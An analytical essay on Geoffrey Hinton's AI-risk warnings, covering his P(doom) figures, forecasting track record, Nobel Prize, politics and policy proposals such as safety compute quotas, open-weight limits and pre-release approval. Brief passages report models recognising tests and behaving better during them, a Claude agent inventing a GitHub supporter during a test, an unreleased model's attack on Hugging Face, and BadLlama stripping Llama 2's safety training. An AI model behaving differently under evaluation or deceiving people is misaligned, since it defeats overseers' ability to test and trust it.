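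Hinton replied in The Guardian in October that he was only pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said that nobody would get on a bus after hearing it had a 10% chance of crashing.

The bus example works because the decision doesn't depend on an exact probability. Suppose a journey is worth B to a passenger and a crash would cost L. Taking the bus makes sense only if

p × L < B

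where p is the chance of a crash. If a crash is a thousand times as bad as the journey is good, the passenger should stay off whenever p is above 0.1%. It makes no difference whether p is 5% or 20%, and even the 1% in the El País headline would be ten times too high. Hinton's argument therefore needs only the claim that the risk is well above some small threshold, which is close to the lower bound he gave CBS in 2025.

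But he still needs that claim, so he cannot dismiss the number as just a way of speaking. People ride buses because the chance of a crash is tiny, and they know roughly how tiny because governments keep records of crashes. No such records exist for superintelligence. Hinton's comparison is also misleading about the alternatives, since a passenger can wait for the next bus, while a society that gave up AI would lose new medicines and might see a rival country go ahead. Hinton does not recommend giving up AI. He called a pause in development unrealistic in 2023, and he wants companies to fix the safety problems while development continues.

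### The case against such numbers

Others have argued better than Huang that the figure is unscientific. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She contrasts it with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which rest on a century of safety data. She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write that forecasters of AI extinction "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models". In the essay she quotes, they consider three ways to justify a probability. A forecaster can count past cases, as an insurer does, but no past case is similar enough. A forecaster can calculate from a tested theory, as an astronomer does for an asteroid, but there is no such theory of superintelligence. The third way is personal judgement, and they see no reason for governments to rely on it.

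Hinton would agree with much of this, since he has called his own figure a wild guess. But people tend to repeat the percentage without that qualification. Even critics get details wrong. Shendruk, for example, restates Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which cuts the period by more than half.

Combining many opinions does not remove the problem. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including AI experts and forecasters with good records, about threats to humanity by 2100. According to Shendruk, answers on AI extinction ranged from 0% to about 75% in nearly every group, and the highest group median was 4.75%. She argues that an average of baseless numbers is also baseless. There is also some reason to doubt the low medians. The institute later reported that the best forecasters in the exercise had given AI only a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International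 Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year.

There is a further difficulty about ever checking the figures. The economist Tim Harford discusses it in a column, Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, using the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them define an event precisely, set a deadline and wait. Waiting is an unsatisfactory test when the event is the death of everyone. One common way to score a forecast makes this plain:

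score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. If people survive, a forecast of 10% scores 0.01 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001. Forecasts can be scored only if people survive, so the lower forecast will always get the better score, whether or not it was the better estimate.

Tetlock and others are trying to get around this problem with the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast a series of disasters of increasing size, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. People can judge the forecasts by whether the smaller disasters happen. Harford reports that the systems' forecasts for AI killing roughly a billion people are below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Extinction cannot be more likely than that, because it would include those billion deaths. The forecasts therefore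 contradict Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% by 2036, which Hinton found reasonable. It is awkward to ask AI systems how dangerous AI is, but events over the next few years will partly test their forecasts.

Harford worries more that an accurate number can still be useless. He recalls a manufacturer of mainframe computers that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would want that power in mainframes, laptops or game consoles. Similarly, even if people agreed on a P(doom) of 10%, a government would not know from that figure whether to worry first about cyberattacks, viruses or AI agents that escape from a test.

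### The case for stating them

The alternative to a rough number is usually a vague phrase, which can be worse. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who helped write the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Hinton's 2023 phrase "not inconceivable" is even vaguer, because someone who thought the risk was one in a million could also have used it.

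Giving a number also makes disagreements easier to see. If Hinton had called the danger "real" in both the *Newsnight* and El País interviews, nobody would have noticed a conflict between them. People who refuse to give a number still have to act on some assumption about the risk. Huang's advice to stop predicting leaves companies building more powerful AI as fast as they can, which is sensible only if the risk is small. Huang has no better data for assuming a small risk than Hinton has for estimating 10%.

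On balance, Hinton is right to give a figure, but a range of 10% to 20% suggests more precision than a wild guess can have. His bounds of 1% and 99% are a more honest account of what he knows, and even a 1% risk is high enough to justify a great deal of safety research.

### The radiology forecast

Huang's other charge, that all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong, is easier to check. Hinton's best-known mistake dates from November 2016, when he told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed it might take ten.

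Ten years later, radiologists are still reading scans. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), Deena Mousa reported that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology positions that year and that vacancies were at an all-time high. Average pay had risen 48% since 2015, to $520,000. This happened even though US regulators had approved more than 700 AI models for radiology. Many of these models do one narrow job, such as detecting a stroke on a particular kind of scan, and hospitals have found that models that do well in tests can do worse on their own patients.

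Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the analysis of images. He was more candid in June 2026, when he said in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* that "there's a whole bunch of reasons why that was a bad prediction" and gave two of them.

One explanation, probably overstated, is that demand for health care is elastic, meaning that people use much more of it when it gets cheaper. If AI helps radiologists read scans faster, each scan costs less and doctors order more of them. But suppose the radiologist's time accounts for 40% of the cost of a scan and AI halves that time. The scan becomes 20% cheaper, but hospitals will need as many radiologists as before only if the number of scans doubles. It would be surprising if a 20% saving did that by itself. Ageing populations and the modest time savings from existing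 software have probably mattered more.

His second reason, that he had not known what radiologists do, is more convincing. He had based his idea of the job on a former student with a medical degree who "didn't particularly like people" and had taken a job only interpreting scans. Most radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, plan treatments and supervise staff. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images.

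Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few difficult ones, but says he was "way early". He also played the remark down as "just a lecture at a hospital", although the recording that made it famous comes from a conference run by the University of Toronto's business school. His advice was worse than his forecast, because radiologists take many years to train and the present shortage would be more severe if medical schools had listened to him in 2016.

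The mistake bears on his estimate of AI takeover. He was right that neural networks would become good at a task, but wrong about how quickly this would change an institution full of people, rules and other tasks. The takeover argument relies on a similar step, that an AI system smarter than people would gain control of what they run. Hinton may be underestimating the obstacles again, although a superintelligence seeking control would not wait for institutions to adopt it, as ordinary software must wait for hospitals.

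He may also be repeating the mistake with other jobs. In the same interview he said that AI would replace all call-centre workers, because that market is "not so elastic". The interviewer objected that companies using AI for simple calls are finding that their staff spend longer on the difficult ones and do more for each customer. Much the same happened in radiology. What happens to call-centre jobs over the next few years will be a fair test of Hinton's distinction between elastic and inelastic markets.

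### What he got right and what he got too late

Hinton's biggest prediction was correct. He maintained from the 1970s that networks that learn would outperform programs built from hand-written rules, and for about 40 years most of his field thought he was wrong. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has particular reason to know this, because AlexNet, the 2012 network that settled the matter for many researchers, ran on two Nvidia graphics cards, and Nvidia owes much of its present size to what followed. Hinton says he told a conference of about 1,000 researchers in 2009 to buy the company's cards.

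The claim that "all of his predictions have been wrong" is therefore false. But one great success is limited evidence of skill at forecasting. Many scientists spend their lives on unfashionable ideas, and people mostly remember the ones who turned out to be right. The bet also had no deadline, and it was more about the direction of progress than how far it would go. Looking back on his 1983 interview, Wright asks whether even Hinton grasped how powerful his approach was.

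Hinton's forecasts have put the arrival of general AI too far in the future. In 2015 he expected it no sooner than 2070. According to the blog post *Geoffrey Hinton warnings* (2026), he told CBS in March 2023 that general-purpose AI might be less than 20 years away. In September 2026 he told *Newsnight* that his estimate had dropped from 30–50 years to 10–20, and then to perhaps 10 or less. 凤凰网 interprets these figures as estimates of when a catastrophe could happen, but he was probably referring to the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, because they closely match what he has said about that elsewhere.

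| Forecast | Made | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning networks will outdo hand-written rules | From the 1970s | Right, with no date |
| Human-level AI no sooner than 2070 | 2015 | Abandoned in 2023; looks far too late |
| AI better than radiologists in five years, perhaps ten | 2016 | Wrong about the profession and the timing |
| Smarter-than-human AI in 5 to 20 years | 2023 | Open; the period starts in 2028 |
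| AI surpasses the best mathematicians within a decade | May 2026 | Open; the period ends in 2036 |
| AI replaces all call-centre workers | June 2026 | Open, with no date |

Hinton expected change much too soon in one profession and much too late in AI in general, so a listener cannot correct his estimates simply by assuming that he exaggerates.

Hinton made the forecast about mathematicians in late May 2026, on the day an AI proved the Erdős result. According to Lichtenberg, he reasoned that in a closed system such as mathematics, an AI can keep improving without new data from people because it can produce its own conjectures, test them and learn from its failures. The proof was early evidence for the forecast, but one theorem is not enough to confirm it.

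The best mathematicians prove theorems, but they also invent theories and decide which questions are worth asking. Whether AI has surpassed them will therefore depend partly on which of these abilities people count.

Hinton's newest warning, which Kennedy reported in November 2026, is that an AI "Chernobyl" is coming. Tetlock's method suits this warning better than one about extinction, because people would survive an accident on that scale and could observe it. Before anyone could score the forecast, Hinton would have to specify how many deaths or how much damage would count, and by what year.

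## What the 2024 Nobel Prize changed

Hinton was already famous for his warnings when he won a Nobel Prize, and the press immediately linked the prize to them. Confino (2024), in *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*, compared him to Oppenheimer and Einstein, who agonised over the weapons their physics had made possible. But the prize was for work Hinton did in the 1980s, about 40 years before he began warning the public.

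The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) announced on 8 October that Hinton and John Hopfield of Princeton University would share the physics prize "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". They split 11 million Swedish kronor equally. The award involved no judgement about the dangers of AI, although the Nobel institutions do sometimes honour scientists for warnings. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the atomic bomb project, shared the 1995 Peace Prize for his campaign against nuclear weapons.

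### Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines

A Hopfield network stores patterns and can recover them from damaged copies. Suppose each unit is a pixel, with a state s of +1 for white and −1 for black. The network has an "energy", a formula that physicists also use for materials in which each atom is a tiny magnet:

E = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, and the sum counts each pair once. Storing a picture means setting a positive weight between pixels that match and a negative weight between pixels that differ, which gives the picture a low energy. For example, with weights of +1 and −1, a three-pixel picture of white, white, black has an energy of −3. If damage turns the middle pixel black, the energy rises to +1. Changing that pixel back is the only single-pixel change that lowers the energy, so the network makes it and recovers the picture.

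Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski built the Boltzmann machine on this idea. Its units switch on and off partly at random, and it visits each overall state s with a probability that falls as the energy rises:

P(s) ∝ e^(−E(s)/T)

T is a "temperature" that sets how random the units are. Ludwig Boltzmann used the same law in the 19th century to describe the molecules of a gas. A Boltzmann machine can also have hidden units, which stand for features of the data instead of individual pixels. It learns by comparing two averages:

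Δwᵢⱼ = ε (⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩ with data − ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩ running freely)

The weight between two units increases if they agree more often when the machine is processing real examples than when it runs by itself. Eventually the machine produces patterns like its examples on its own. Each connection needs information only from the two units it joins, which a brain cell could plausibly have. Hinton recalled in the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* that he and Sejnowski were convinced this was how the brain works, and thought they might win the Nobel Prize in medicine for it.

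### Whether it was physics

Some physicists complained within minutes of the announcement. Jonathan Pritchard, an astrophysicist at Imperial College London, wrote that the Nobel committee "got hit by AI hype", according to Scientific American's *AI Comes to the Nobels* (2024). The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said the work belonged to computer science and that physicists had lost their one annual chance to explain their subject to friends and family. Others were pleased. Matt Strassler of Harvard said the research belonged to physics, mathematics, computer science and neuroscience, and Giorgio Parisi, who shared the 2021 physics prize, wanted the award to cover more of what physics had become. The science writer Anil Ananthaswamy pointed out that the Nobels have often rewarded practical inventions, such as the laser.

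Hinton told reporters that he had dropped out of physics after his first year at university, according to the University of Toronto's *‘Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize makes headlines around the world*. He told Cade Metz of The New York Times that a Nobel Prize for computer science would have suited the work better, if there were one. He also said that Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines depended heavily on physics, but that backpropagation, the method behind today's AI, "has less to do with physics".

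The defenders have the better case about the cited work, since both kinds of network take their central equation from physics. The critics are right that this work is not what made neural networks important to the world. Hinton compared Boltzmann machines to an enzyme, which gets a reaction over a barrier without being part of the final product. Researchers used Boltzmann machines to find good starting weights for networks with many layers, which they then trained by backpropagation. They stopped once they learned to train such networks directly.

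The Academy honoured the part of Hinton's work furthest from current AI. His work on backpropagation and AlexNet is better evidence than the research the Academy cited that he understands systems like ChatGPT.

### How he used the occasion

Within an hour of learning that he had won the Nobel Prize, Hinton gave his first interview as a laureate, to Nobel Prize Outreach. Asked what should be done about the dangers of AI, he said everyone knows that the answer to climate change is to stop burning carbon, but he had no similar answer for keeping control of AI. "I wish I had a sort of simple recipe," he said. He wanted much more research on the problem and thought governments should make companies pay for it.

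The interviewer suggested the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to limit their own genetic engineering experiments, as a precedent. Hinton admired what they had done but expected it to be much harder with AI, because AI has far more practical uses than the techniques the biologists were restricting. His caution was sensible, since the biologists also had few companies to contend with.

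Later that day, in opening remarks at an online press conference held by the University of Toronto, Hinton said he was "particularly proud" that "one of my students fired Sam Altman". He meant Ilya Sutskever, who had helped OpenAI's board remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023. When a reporter asked him to explain, Hinton said OpenAI had set out to develop AI safely but that Altman turned out to be "much less concerned with safety than with profits", according to ABC News' *AI is having its Nobel moment* (2024). OpenAI replied that it was proud of "delivering the most capable and safest AI systems".

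When Hinton joked about the firing, he did not mention that Altman was back in charge within five days, or that Sutskever had by then said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in it. Hinton's criticism of OpenAI's priorities may still be right, but he had never worked there, and winning a Nobel Prize for his work on Boltzmann machines gave him no special knowledge of Altman's motives. The University of Toronto omitted the remark from its summary of the event, *In his words*, which focuses on his thanks to colleagues and his plea for the best young researchers to work on safety.

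At the Nobel banquet in Stockholm on 10 December, Hinton predicted that AI would provide "highly intelligent and knowledgeable assistants" but said governments must give "urgent and forceful attention" to harmful uses, including mass surveillance and new weapons (Hemmadi, 2024, *Smarter-than-human digital beings ‘no longer science fiction,’ Hinton says in Nobel speech*). Two days earlier, he had explained Boltzmann machines in his Nobel lecture.

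Hinton gave his prize money away. Half of his 5.5 million kronor went to a Canadian organisation that trains people in Indigenous communities to produce safe drinking water. He intended the other half for Sejnowski, because in the 1980s they had agreed to split the money if only one of them won a Nobel Prize for the Boltzmann machine. Sejnowski refused it because the Academy had also honoured later work. They compromised by setting up a prize in Sejnowski's name for young researchers with "crazy theories of how the brain works". Hinton thinks Sejnowski "could easily have been the third person" to share the Nobel.

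None of this money went to AI safety, which he was asking governments to make companies fund. That isn't much of an inconsistency, because each half, roughly a quarter of a million US dollars, would have bought very little of the computing power he wanted companies to provide for safety research.

### What he expected it to do for him

Hinton gave two slightly different answers about how the prize would affect his credibility. In the first telephone interview, he hoped it would make him "more credible when I say these things really do understand what they're saying", a point about how language models work, aimed at linguists who follow Noam Chomsky. By December, he hoped it would also lend credibility to his warnings. "It will be useful when I talk about AI risks," he said in the University of Toronto's *As his public stature grows* (2024). "It will make people take me more seriously."

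The university supported this with anecdotes. Strangers were asking Hinton for selfies, and a flight attendant announced over the intercom that he was on board. He was getting a great many requests for interviews and podcasts, and had been invited to a webinar with Nobel Peace Prize winners about whether AI should help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The webinar invitation is the best evidence, since the other guests were there as laureates and he probably was too.

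But these stories come from a university that had reason to celebrate, and they include no count of his interviews or invitations before the prize. Hinton had appeared on CNN, the BBC and PBS within about a week of leaving Google, and on *60 Minutes* that October. News coverage of AI was also growing for reasons unrelated to him. A rise in mentions of his name after October 2024 would by itself be weak evidence of the prize's effect.

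Yoshua Bengio would make a good comparison, because he shared the Turing Award with Hinton and gives similar warnings but has no Nobel. If mentions of Hinton had tripled over some period while mentions of Bengio doubled, the prize might account for the extra 50%. Hopfield is a rougher comparison. He shared the Nobel with Hinton, had signed the 2023 pause letter that Hinton did not, and told reporters that he found recent advances in AI "very unnerving". But he was 91 and did not go on to campaign, and few people outside science could name him today, which suggests that a Nobel does little for a warning unless the winner keeps repeating it.

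*Nobel and novice* (2022), by Jürgen Huber and colleagues, provides better evidence that a laureate's name can persuade. Huber's team invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and a little-known younger colleague. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the paper, and others saw the same text with only the colleague's name. More than 20% of those who saw Smith's name recommended accepting the paper, compared with less than 2% of those who saw the colleague's.

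Those reviewers were specialists who could read the whole argument. A television audience has less information and may rely on reputation even more, though the experiment did not test this. It also could not separate the effect of Smith's prize from that of the rest of his long career. Hinton was probably right that people would take him more seriously, but that does not mean they have a better reason to believe him.

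### The argument from authority

Hinton's Nobel Prize was in physics, but he uses it to address the audience that worried the economist Friedrich Hayek. At the 1974 Nobel banquet, Hayek said that he would have advised against creating a prize in economics. He thought that a laureate in the natural sciences mostly influences fellow experts, who will soon correct him if he goes beyond his competence, whereas an economist influences politicians, journalists and the public, who cannot correct him.

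For anyone who already knew Hinton's record, the prize should have changed almost nothing. The effect of new evidence on the odds that a claim is true depends on how much more likely that evidence is if the claim is right:

odds after = odds before × P(prize | warning right) / P(prize | warning wrong)

The prize is almost no evidence about whether AI will escape human control, because the Academy would have honoured Boltzmann machines either way. Hinton learned nothing new about the danger by winning it. To someone who had never heard of him, the prize was useful evidence that he understands neural networks, but so was the Turing Award five years earlier.

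Hinton's expertise matters most on the question of how networks learn. He said in December 2024 that because a network gets its structure from data, "we don't exactly know how it's going to work". Hinton is an excellent person to explain this to politicians who think that programmers write every behaviour into an AI, as they do with ordinary software, and who will therefore badly misjudge how easily a company can fix a dangerous model.

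He has less authority on how fast AI will improve, even though it is a technical subject. He followed the research closely for decades and still thought, until 2023, that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. Other experts have erred in the opposite direction. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI whose Nobel was in economics, was the only person before Hinton to win both a Nobel and a Turing Award, according to ABC News. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

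On politics and economics, Hinton is a well-informed amateur. He was wrong about radiologists because he did not know what they do all day, which his knowledge of neural networks could not have taught him. Experts in the relevant subject do not necessarily forecast well either. Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 political experts over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did only slightly better than chance and failed to beat simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends will continue. The experts most in demand with the media tended to be more overconfident, which is a bad sign for Hinton's forecasts now that the prize has made him more famous.

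There is still a strong case for listening to Hinton outside his field. Nobody is an established expert on how societies respond to machines smarter than people, so others who comment on the subject are guessing too. Many people with comparable technical knowledge work for companies that profit from AI, and he no longer does. A warning also requires less knowledge than a plan. An engineer who finds cracks in a bridge can tell the mayor to close it without knowing how to pay for a new one. AI policy also depends on technical questions. A government cannot decide whether to trust companies to test their own models without some idea of whether the tests work.

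Engineers who inspect a bridge will usually agree about its cracks, but AI researchers disagree about the danger Hinton describes. Yann LeCun has examined much the same evidence and calls an AI takeover science fiction. The 2024 Nobel laureates were also on different sides. The day after Hinton's prize, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the chemistry prize for using AI to predict the structures of proteins, and Hassabis runs one of the laboratories racing to build more capable systems. When experts disagree like this, one expert's worry is a good reason to investigate the danger but a poor reason to accept his estimate of it.

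Hinton's career is an awkward argument for deferring to experts, because for decades most AI experts told him that neural networks would never work. He says he persisted partly because, as a child, he heard a radio debate about continental drift, a theory that nearly all geologists had dismissed but that turned out to be correct. He advises young researchers to keep an unpopular idea until they understand why it is wrong, and admits that most such ideas are wrong. Someone following this advice would check Hinton's arguments about AI risk and give little weight to his Nobel Prize.

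Hinton has also been modest at times about his authority. In Stockholm he said that "we really don't know" what will happen, and that it was "crazy" to claim either that everything will be fine or that AI will inevitably take over.

### Donald Trump and party politics

By 2026 Hinton was using interviews to oppose Donald Trump as well as to warn about AI. In June he told Scientific American that American science was in a "dire state" because Trump was "doing everything he can to undermine it". He objected to cancelled grants, attacks on universities and obstacles for foreign students, and he advised young scientists who were not American citizens to be very cautious about working in the United States. When asked what made him optimistic, he cited the midterms.

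Hinton knows a lot about this subject because he has spent his life in universities and worked with students from many countries, and graduate students produced much of the research that made neural networks succeed. But in his answer about the midterms, he said he hoped one party would lose, which showed Republican readers which side he was on.

He went much further in an interview with The Guardian on 13 October, in which he called Trump "a corrupt, senile felon". Boniello (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ Shreds Trump in New Interview as ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, also quoted his more substantial remarks. Trump had recently declared that the United States would call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Hinton objected that superintelligence has clearly meant AI smarter than people for at least 20 years. "You can't make it smarter than people just by calling it smarter than people,"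 he said. He also attacked Trump's suggestion that the AI industry could regulate itself, and asked whether tobacco companies should have designed the warnings on cigarette packets, so that they could print them in tiny dark grey letters on black.

The complaint about the word is within Hinton's expertise, and it matters because a law about superintelligence would be hard to write if the government used the same word for every chatbot. The tobacco comparison is a reasonable political argument that needs no expertise in AI. The insult does not help to show that AI companies need outside regulation. A New York jury did convict Trump in 2024 of falsifying business records, but "senile" is a medical judgement that Hinton is not qualified to make.

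Two articles on left-leaning sites led with Hinton's insult to Trump: Yemi's *Nobel scientist calls Trump 'senile felon' and spots a troubling flaw* (2026), which attached the prize directly to the insult, and Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Geoffrey Hinton Says Trump Knows 'Almost Nothing' About AI* (2026) led with the argument about superintelligence, and Constantin led with "alien beings" and Hinton's reply to Jensen Huang. These are a handful of articles, not a systematic count. But on the same day, Hinton and about 400 other scientists had published an open letter about AI systems that can hack, and readers who saw only the headlines about Trump would not have learned of it.

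It is harder to establish whether the remarks reduced his influence with Republicans. Ten days later, the conservative magazine The New American was still covering his warnings. In its article *We're Toast*, Duke (2026) discussed Hinton's proposal to make AI "really care about us" and asked how anyone would do it. At least one writer on the right was therefore still paying attention, but the article is weak evidence of Hinton's influence on Republican senators. A proper test would compare Republicans' trust in Hinton before and after the interview, or check whether Republican officials kept inviting him.

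An experiment on a similar case suggests that there was probably some loss of trust. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. For *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Floyd Jiuyun Zhang surveyed more than 4,000 Americans and showed some of them a summary of the endorsement. Trump supporters who saw it trusted the journal much less and were less willing to read its articles about vaccines. They also lost some trust in scientists generally. Biden supporters trusted the journal only slightly more, if at all, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

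Hinton's insult was harsher than *Nature*'s endorsement, although he is one man rather than a journal and some Republicans may already have known his politics. He also had less to gain than *Nature* did, since he needs support from both parties. Four weeks earlier, he had addressed a briefing for senators at the Capitol. He could have made all his points about self-regulation and the meaning of superintelligence without the insult.

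## What he asked governments and companies to do

Hinton made almost no specific requests in 2023, but he had a list of them by the time he addressed senators in September 2026. "I'm just sounding the alarm," he said at his home in London, in an early interview for the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*. In November 2023, Joshua Rothman asked him what people should do, in a conversation released as The New Yorker's *It's Far Too Late to Stop Artificial Intelligence*. Hinton replied that he didn't know. He thought it was "not unreasonable" for people to wish that AI would go away, but said it was too useful for that to happen.

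Hinton still doesn't know how to keep control of AI smarter than people, but he began to support rules that would make companies work on the problem and let outsiders check the results. He did so earlier than his answer to Rothman suggests. In October 2023, he and 23 other experts published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a short policy paper. They asked companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and governments to prepare to license the most powerful models. Most of his later requests are versions of ideas in that paper.

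### A third of the computing power

Hinton made his most concrete request to companies in April 2025, when he told CBS that AI laboratories should devote "like a third" of their computing power to safety research. CBS then asked the laboratories what share they used for safety, and none gave a number.

The request makes sense because modern safety research takes a lot of computing. Researchers have to train models in different ways, run thousands of tests on them and examine what happens inside them. A law requiring every large developer to devote the same share of its computing to safety would also remove a company's usual excuse, which is that it will fall behind if it devotes more to safety than its rivals do.

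Such a law would be hard to write. It would have to specify whether the third applies to all of a company's computing power or only to the part used for research. If a company uses 40% of its computing power for research and the rest to serve customers, a third of the research portion is only about 13% of the total. The law would also have to define safety research. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer, but it also makes it easier to sell, and a company could meet much of its quota by relabelling work it already planned to do.

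OpenAI's broken promise shows why the details matter. In July 2023 the company said it would give a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to work on controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported the following May that the team had never received anything close to that, and OpenAI disbanded it. But even a kept promise would have shrunk. If a company's computing power triples every year, it has 27 times as much after three years, and the original 20% has become

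20% / 27 ≈ 0.7%

A rule would therefore have to apply to current computing power, and independent auditors would need to see the accounts. Nobody has shown that a third is the right amount, and it is more a bargaining position than a calculated figure. But the laboratories have not disclosed their present share, which makes it hard for them to argue that a third is too much.

### Limits on releasing weights

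A company that releases a model's weights lets anyone download and run it. Hinton opposes this for the most powerful models and has compared it to letting people buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American electronics chain.

His reason is that altering a model costs far less than training one. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips and at least tens of millions of dollars, which keeps most criminals and small terrorist groups from doing it. Once the weights are public, a group can skip that stage and fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on the group's own examples. In the 2023 study *BadLlama*, Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A company that finds its model is dangerous can withdraw its chatbot but not the weights that people have already copied.

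Open release also has benefits. It lets university researchers examine a model's weights, and much work on how networks represent ideas has used open models. Small companies can build on these models without paying a large competitor. Yann LeCun has long argued that open models keep a few firms from controlling everyone's access to information. In July 2026, an open letter defended open-weight models. AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes that letter and another that called for control over the pace of AI development.

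In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, considered the question and decided that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and that the government should monitor the risks. That was a reasonable answer for the models of the time, but it needs regular review because the danger depends on what the newest model can do.

Hinton's comparison with nuclear weapons is too strong for most models that companies have released. It better suits a future model that could guide an amateur through making a virus. But even then, one country's limit on releases would be incomplete, because Chinese companies release the weights of many strong models. Such a limit would also not have prevented the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which came from an unreleased model.

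### Approval before release

By 2026 Hinton was asking for pre-release approval, which would require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it, as drug makers must for medicines. Ma reports that Hinton told The Atlantic that senators had responded well to the comparison with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator.

A drug company must test a new medicine in the laboratory and on animals. It then tries the medicine on a small number of healthy people or patients, on a larger group to look for an effect, and finally on hundreds or thousands of patients to compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment. The FDA reviews the results and can refuse approval. Because the company has to show that the medicine is safe and effective, the regulator does not have to wait for people to be hurt before it acts. Under a similar system for AI, a developer would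 submit its test results and the model itself to a regulator, which would run its own tests and then allow the release, forbid it or attach conditions.

The alternative is liability, under which companies release what they like and pay for any damage. That works for many products because a court can order compensation for the victims afterwards, but it would not work for the danger that worries Hinton most, which is AI taking over. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," he told The Guardian, as quoted by Constantin.

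Hinton also wants the government to have independent evaluators. A company that tests its own product has a reason to interpret doubtful results generously. Anthropic had called for slower development of the most advanced models, and OpenAI and SpaceX had supported the call. According to Ma, Hinton considered this better than nothing but not good enough. In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord on safety measures, but it is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

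Governments can block the access that outside testing depends on. Reuters reports that the Trump administration had stopped American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, and lifted the block on 11 October. A law could guarantee such access, whereas an informal arrangement lasts only while the politicians and companies involved want it to.

### Whether anyone can test for takeover

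Hinton's comparison with drugs is weakest on testing, where he most needs it to hold. A drug works the same way whether or not it is being tested, but AI models can sometimes recognise a test, as Hinton himself has pointed out, and may behave better during it.

Rare failures are a problem even with an honest model. Suppose that a model does something disastrous with probability p each time it runs, and that evaluators run it n times without seeing a failure. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, comes from solving

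(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A thousand clean tests therefore show only that the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. To show that it is below one in a million, evaluators would need about three million clean tests, all resembling real use. No test can fully resemble a situation in which the model has far more power than its testers.

This is a serious objection to any claim that a regulator could certify a superintelligence as safe, but a much weaker one to testing. It is easier for evaluators to show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, so a regulator that could only block models with visible faults would still have plenty of useful work. Britain's institute, for example, caught a Claude agent inventing a supporter on GitHub because it was running a test.

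Timing is another difficulty. The FDA's target for a standard review is ten months, on top of years of trials. AI companies release new models every few months, so a review that slow would often finish after the model had been replaced. Approval at release would also come too late to prevent accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face attack, so a regulator would need authority over testing and internal use as well.

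Approval also costs money, so critics such as Andrew Ng argue that regulation protects large firms from new competitors. This argument has some support, since a $10 million review would add 10% to the cost of a model that took $100 million to train but only 1% to that of a $1 billion model. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting cheaper models, but it would remain for the few challengers that can afford to build a leading model and are still much poorer than Google.

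### California's SB 1047

Hinton's first big legislative fight was over SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train, as well as some costly modifications of them. Developers of these models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut down the copies they controlled, hire outside auditors and report serious incidents. The attorney general could have sued if a developer's violation led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, or posed an imminent threat. The bill was considerably milder than drug regulation because it did not require a licence.

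In August 2024 Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders in support of the state's AI safety bill, SB 1047, calling it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill. After it was amended, Anthropic decided that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune that the bill would hurt open-source developers and university research, because companies would stop sharing models if they might be responsible for how others used them.

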